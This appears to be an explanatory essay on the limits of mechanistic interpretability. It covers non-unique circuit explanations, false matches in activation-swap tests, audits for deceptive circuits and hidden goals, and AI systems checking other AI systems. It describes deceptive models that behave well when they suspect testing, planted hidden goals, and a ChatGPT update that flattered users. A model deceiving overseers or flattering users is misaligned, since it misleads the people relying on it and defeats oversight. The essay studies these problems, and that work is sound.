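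The complaint that the tool's descriptions can be made up is fair, since its makers found many false claims in them. But an auditing agent that finds a hidden goal four times as often has still learned something true about the model, even if nobody can explain how the tool produced the description. A developer with a release date would accept these flaws to get better audits, though a scientist might not.

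In reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would be useful, and thought they would have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Others answered that most progress comes from incremental work, and that curiosity without much strategy is also part of how AI became dangerous. A long-time sceptic of interpretability welcomed the change of direction and thought the disappointing results had been foreseeable for years.

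The Newton comparison is hard to use as a guide because it is drawn from the cases where curiosity succeeded. It does illustrate a real drawback of choosing problems by their expected use. Both companies now choose work partly by what they can test on current models, and a discovery that would change which tests seem worth running may not look promising by that standard.

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents still work on the ambitious version, including Gao and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Some researchers reject the choice between the two camps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp is right about something important and that each misses something. It presents a method called predictive concept decoders, which trains one network to compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts and another to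 answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list. The list has to be readable and support correct predictions, so the training rewards part of what each camp wants.

Nanda and colleagues propose judging ambitious interpretability work as they judge their own, by how well it does on tasks. The task could be as simple as finding a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. A correct theory of the model ought to help with such tasks, so this standard gives understanding more credit than *The pragmatic interpretability trap* suggests. But it can undervalue an unfinished theory. A map of 60% of a model's mechanisms might do worse than a well-chosen prompt on every task available today and still be most of the way to something no prompt could do.

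## Can anyone know that an explanation is true and complete?

Suppose the ambitious project succeeds, and a team produces a readable account of how a language model does something that passes every test the team tries. Other accounts might have passed the same tests, and this one might leave out something important. Better tools may not settle either doubt, because both are about how much an experiment can prove.

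### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual standards pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including these two:

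| A | B | A or B | A and B | Method 1: "or" but not "and" | A but not B | B but not A | Method 2: either of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods agree on every input, so nobody can tell from the outputs which one a network uses. Examining its neurons may not identify the method either, because one neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, giving activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four rows. The neuron is an "or" gate if a researcher counts everything above 0.5 as "on", and an "and" gate if the cut-off is 1.5.

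The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. By deleting parts of it, they found 85 pieces that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each piece could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with two methods for computing XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each candidate by patching in activations from other inputs, and found 159 ways of placing a method in the network that passed perfectly, including some for each method. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible with one another.

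When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they trained had exactly one. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one either, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron would make a circuit wrong.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are far from language models. They also found that a network trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model does many more than four things, so it may also have fewer valid explanations. Some of the disagreement between explanations may also come from reducing continuous numbers to two values. The neuron in the example above adds its inputs, which "or" and "and" both describe only crudely.

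One can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who wants to predict or edit a model could likewise use whichever explanation works, as long as the explanations agree on the inputs that matter. A safety auditor has a harder problem, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one.

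### When the method of matching does the work

Researchers who look for an algorithm in a language model rarely expect each step to sit in its own neurons. They first transform the activations with a reversible function, φ, which is meant to gather each step's value in one place. They then swap that value for the one from another input and reverse the transformation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with one part taken from φ(h_other))

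If the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts, researchers count this as evidence that the model runs the algorithm. Training finds the φ for which the swaps most often produce the predicted change.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under a few assumptions, this test is worthless if φ can be any reversible function, because every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce distinct activations in every layer and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. A complicated enough φ can then in effect do the computing itself, by identifying the input from its activations and writing whichever activation leads to the required output.

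The researchers showed this on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They tested whether small Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, contained a step that detects the order of the names. With a flexible φ, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

But the proof shows only that a suitable φ exists, not that it will work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested φ on names that were not in its training examples, it mostly failed. Testing on new names is therefore a simple way to guard against this kind of false match. Another is to allow only linear transformations, which came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. That result is reassuring, but the restriction assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always.

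Linear transformations can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) made a model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, which no competent model of English does. In a simplified version, each activation has two numbers. The first records gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second sets the verb, which is plural if the number is above zero.

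Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, where the first tracks the subject's gender and the second makes the verb singular if negative and plural if positive. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both need a singular verb, so let their activations be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Now replace the "man" activation's component along the diagonal, the direction halfway between the two axes, with the "woman" activation's component. The activations differ by 2 in the first number, which is 1.41 along the diagonal. Moving the "man" activation that far along the diagonal adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The experiment seems to show that gender controls the verb, but the verb changed only because the swap was made along the diagonal, which turns a difference in the first number into a change in both.

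A plausible explanation can pass an experimental test and still be wrong. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 into the tens column. Researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does the same by replacing its supposed carry signal with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry. If the signal is real, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind worked well when the researchers used a slightly more flexible transformation than usual. But removing the two dimensions they had identified as the carry signal lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the same signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

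This does not discredit every swap experiment. The experiment that replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku used latents from a transcoder trained on general text, rather than a direction found by searching for a successful swap. Ablating the suspected part is a sensible extra test, although backup parts can take over and make it look unimportant.

### Three accounts of shuffling

Networks that learn to combine shuffles are a better-studied example. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a group, which includes a shuffle that changes nothing and, for every shuffle, one that undoes it. A network with one hidden layer can learn to predict the result of combining any two shuffles.

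In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues claimed that these networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues gave a different account of the same kind of network. According to them, each neuron corresponds to a block of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first card to third place. The neuron stays near zero when the combined shuffle is in its block, and otherwise raises the scores of shuffles outside the block.

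In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had both described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai's team did not explain how the network multiplies matrices. Stander's explanation allowed many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers.

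Wu and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of points in the same way as the shuffle rearranges the cards. In the simplest case these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network's score for a candidate answer z is a sum of terms like this one, taken over all ordered pairs of points b and b′:

score(z) = −Σ (b · Pb′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

Here a is a vector the network has learned, and P is the matrix of a shuffle that depends on the inputs and z. When z is the right answer, P leaves every point where it is. Pairs in which b and b′ are the same point then contribute nothing, because b − b′ is zero. If the points are at distance 1 from the centre, any two different ones have a dot product of −0.25, so the other pairs all raise the score or leave it unchanged. When z is wrong, P moves some b′ onto a different point b. Their dot product becomes 1, and the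 pair lowers the score.

The earlier explanations had sounded convincing too, so Wu and colleagues used theirs to prove how accurate each network is. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If they could reduce it by 6, the program proves nothing about that input.

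| Method | Average accuracy it guaranteed, over 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair of shuffles | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The explanation from Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The explanation from Stander and colleagues | 0% | not given |

The program guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, so the average was 50.4%. Many of the networks it failed on worked differently, for example by leaving out some pairs of points. The researchers learned from these failed proofs where their explanation was incomplete, although a proof can also fail because the calculation is too cautious.

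Ordinary experiments had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had changed parts of the network and found nothing that contradicted their account. Wu and colleagues made the same changes in a network that this account could not correctly describe, and the results were still consistent with it.

This history is more hopeful than the XOR results, because a stricter test led to one account that included what was right in the other two. But it took three teams to explain about half of a set of networks with a single hidden layer. A computer can check every input to one of these networks in about two seconds, while nobody can try every input to a language model.

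### How hard is it to find a circuit?

The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. There are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to test them all.

A search can be fast even when there are a huge number of candidates. A list of 144 names has even more possible orders, but a computer can alphabetise it instantly because it doesn't need to try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits. It proves that for many versions of the problem, no method is fast on every network, assuming some widely believed conjectures in computer science. The same is often true even if an approximate answer is enough.

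These worst-case proofs show that some networks would defeat any fast method, but not that trained language models are among them. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. The proofs also concern simpler networks than transformers, and the same paper identified more modest questions that computers can answer quickly. Developers may be able to make the search easier, as OpenAI did by training transformers with very few connections.

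Researchers learned something about GPT-2 from the 26 heads without needing the smallest possible circuit. But to claim that a model has no dangerous circuit, they would need to show that they had found every circuit, and a fast method that usually finds good circuits cannot guarantee that.

### What a clean search shows

An auditor who reports "we found no circuit for deception" has described a search. Whether the model contains such a circuit depends on how much of it the auditor examined and how good the auditor is at recognising deception. If p is the probability before the search that the circuit exists, s the share of the model examined, and d the chance of recognising the circuit in the part examined, then the probability after a search that finds nothing is

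p(1 − sd) / (1 − psd)

Suppose that p is 10% and d is 80%, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm.

| Share examined | Chance of finding the circuit if it exists | Probability that it exists, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 48% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 72% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 80% | 2.2% |

Examining 60% of the model cuts the risk by less than half. Examining all of it still leaves a risk of about one in 46, because the auditor might look at the circuit and not recognise it.

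The table also assumes that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, which understates the risk. Sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss rare concepts, and a mechanism that operates only in unusual situations would probably involve such concepts. If the 60% that the auditor examined had only a 30% chance of containing the circuit, the risk after a clean search would be 7.8%.

It is unclear what total to use when measuring how much of a model has been explained. Researchers can measure how much of the variation in activations a dictionary accounts for, but nobody knows what percentage of the model's mechanisms that represents, and a dangerous mechanism could involve very little variation.

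Auditors can avoid this problem by testing themselves on models with planted goals, which measures s and d together. The AI agent that used natural language autoencoders found a planted goal in about 12% of attempts. If it caught natural deception equally often, one clean report would reduce a risk of 10% to 8.9%. Repeated attempts would help, but less than if the attempts were independent, because repetition doesn't reveal a goal that the tools cannot detect. Goals that arise by themselves may also be harder to find than planted ones.

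In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability tools make too many errors and miss too much for anyone to rule out deception with them. He did not think studying a model's behaviour would be reliable enough either, since a capable deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

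The advice to layer checks is sound if the checks fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each miss half of all deceptive models would together miss a quarter. But if both rely on the model's written reasoning, they may miss the same half.

### Concepts without names

An auditor may also find a mechanism and have no word for it. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that models have concepts that do not match human ones. They proposed adding new words to the language that people and models share. To demonstrate this, they taught a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

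Probes and lenses both depend on existing words, so they may give an unnamed concept the nearest familiar name. That label will be slightly wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

No existing term described the sets of points that the shuffling networks had learned, so Wu and colleagues mathematically defined a new one, "ρ-set". This let them prove things about the networks that they could not prove with older concepts. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Eric Ho, mentions a similar finding in language models, which seem to represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Someone looking only for the addition method taught at school would have missed this method.

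An unfamiliar word can therefore pass the naming test as a label, as long as it correctly predicts when the part is active. This is easier in mathematics, where people can define a new term exactly. It would be much harder to define an unfamiliar concept that a model used to judge whom to trust. People might learn to use a word for it from examples, as children learn most words, without being able to explain what it means.

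### Too large for a person to understand

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that complex systems generally can't be reduced to an account short enough for a person to grasp, and they see no reason why neural networks should be an exception. They prefer to study these networks from the top down, through patterns across many neurons.

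A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. A long book contains about a megabyte of text, so a book-length explanation would be about a million times smaller than the model. Much of what it left out might be unimportant, but someone would have to know which omissions mattered.

Ho replies that biologists have learned a great deal about living things, which are also complex, by studying them at several levels. Researchers who study neural networks have a further advantage because they can measure every part of a network and repeat any experiment. His company's business depends on this being true, but the point about access is correct. However, a complete set of measurements can still be too long to read, which is what worries Hendrycks and Hiscott.

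Most practical questions do not require an account of the whole model. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. According to Ho, OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off", but the company did not discover the extent of the problem until users complained. Anyone investigating such a problem would need to know what the update had changed, which might take no more than a page to describe.

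In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the more limited goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. An argument against complete explanations does not rule this out, since a doctor can detect most tumours without understanding the whole body. But the AI agent that looked for planted goals was far from reliable. It is also hard to tell whether most problems have been detected, because nobody knows how many were missed.

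### Who checks the machines?

If models are too large for people to interpret, other models may have to do it. Ho reports that Goodfire already uses AI agents for its research, with promising results. By late 2026, AI systems had also described neurons in a Qwen model, labelled attribution graphs, named the concepts in Steerling-8B and looked for hidden goals.

Another model judged the neuron descriptions. In the other three cases people supplied the answers or judgements, but only for small samples or artificial problems, and they cannot do that for every neuron in a large model. Suppose an AI system describes a million neurons and 5% of the descriptions are wrong. People who checked 1,000 at random could estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but they would find only about 50 of the 50,000 mistakes. If ten of the million neurons mattered for safety, the sample would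 have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

A second AI system could check the rest, but it might share the first one's blind spots, especially if the same company made both. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability. They propose guardrails for automated work and recommend combining it with human analysis.

The program that Wu and colleagues wrote for the shuffling networks takes an explanation as one of its inputs but does not assume that it is correct. If the explanation is wrong, the program may fail to prove anything, but it will never report a higher accuracy than the network has. An untrustworthy AI could therefore write the explanation, and people would only need to trust the much simpler program that checks it.

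This would solve the problem of supervision if it worked for language models, but so far researchers have done it only for very small networks and for a property with an exact definition, the percentage of right answers. It is much less clear how to define "this model does not deceive people" in a form that a program could check.
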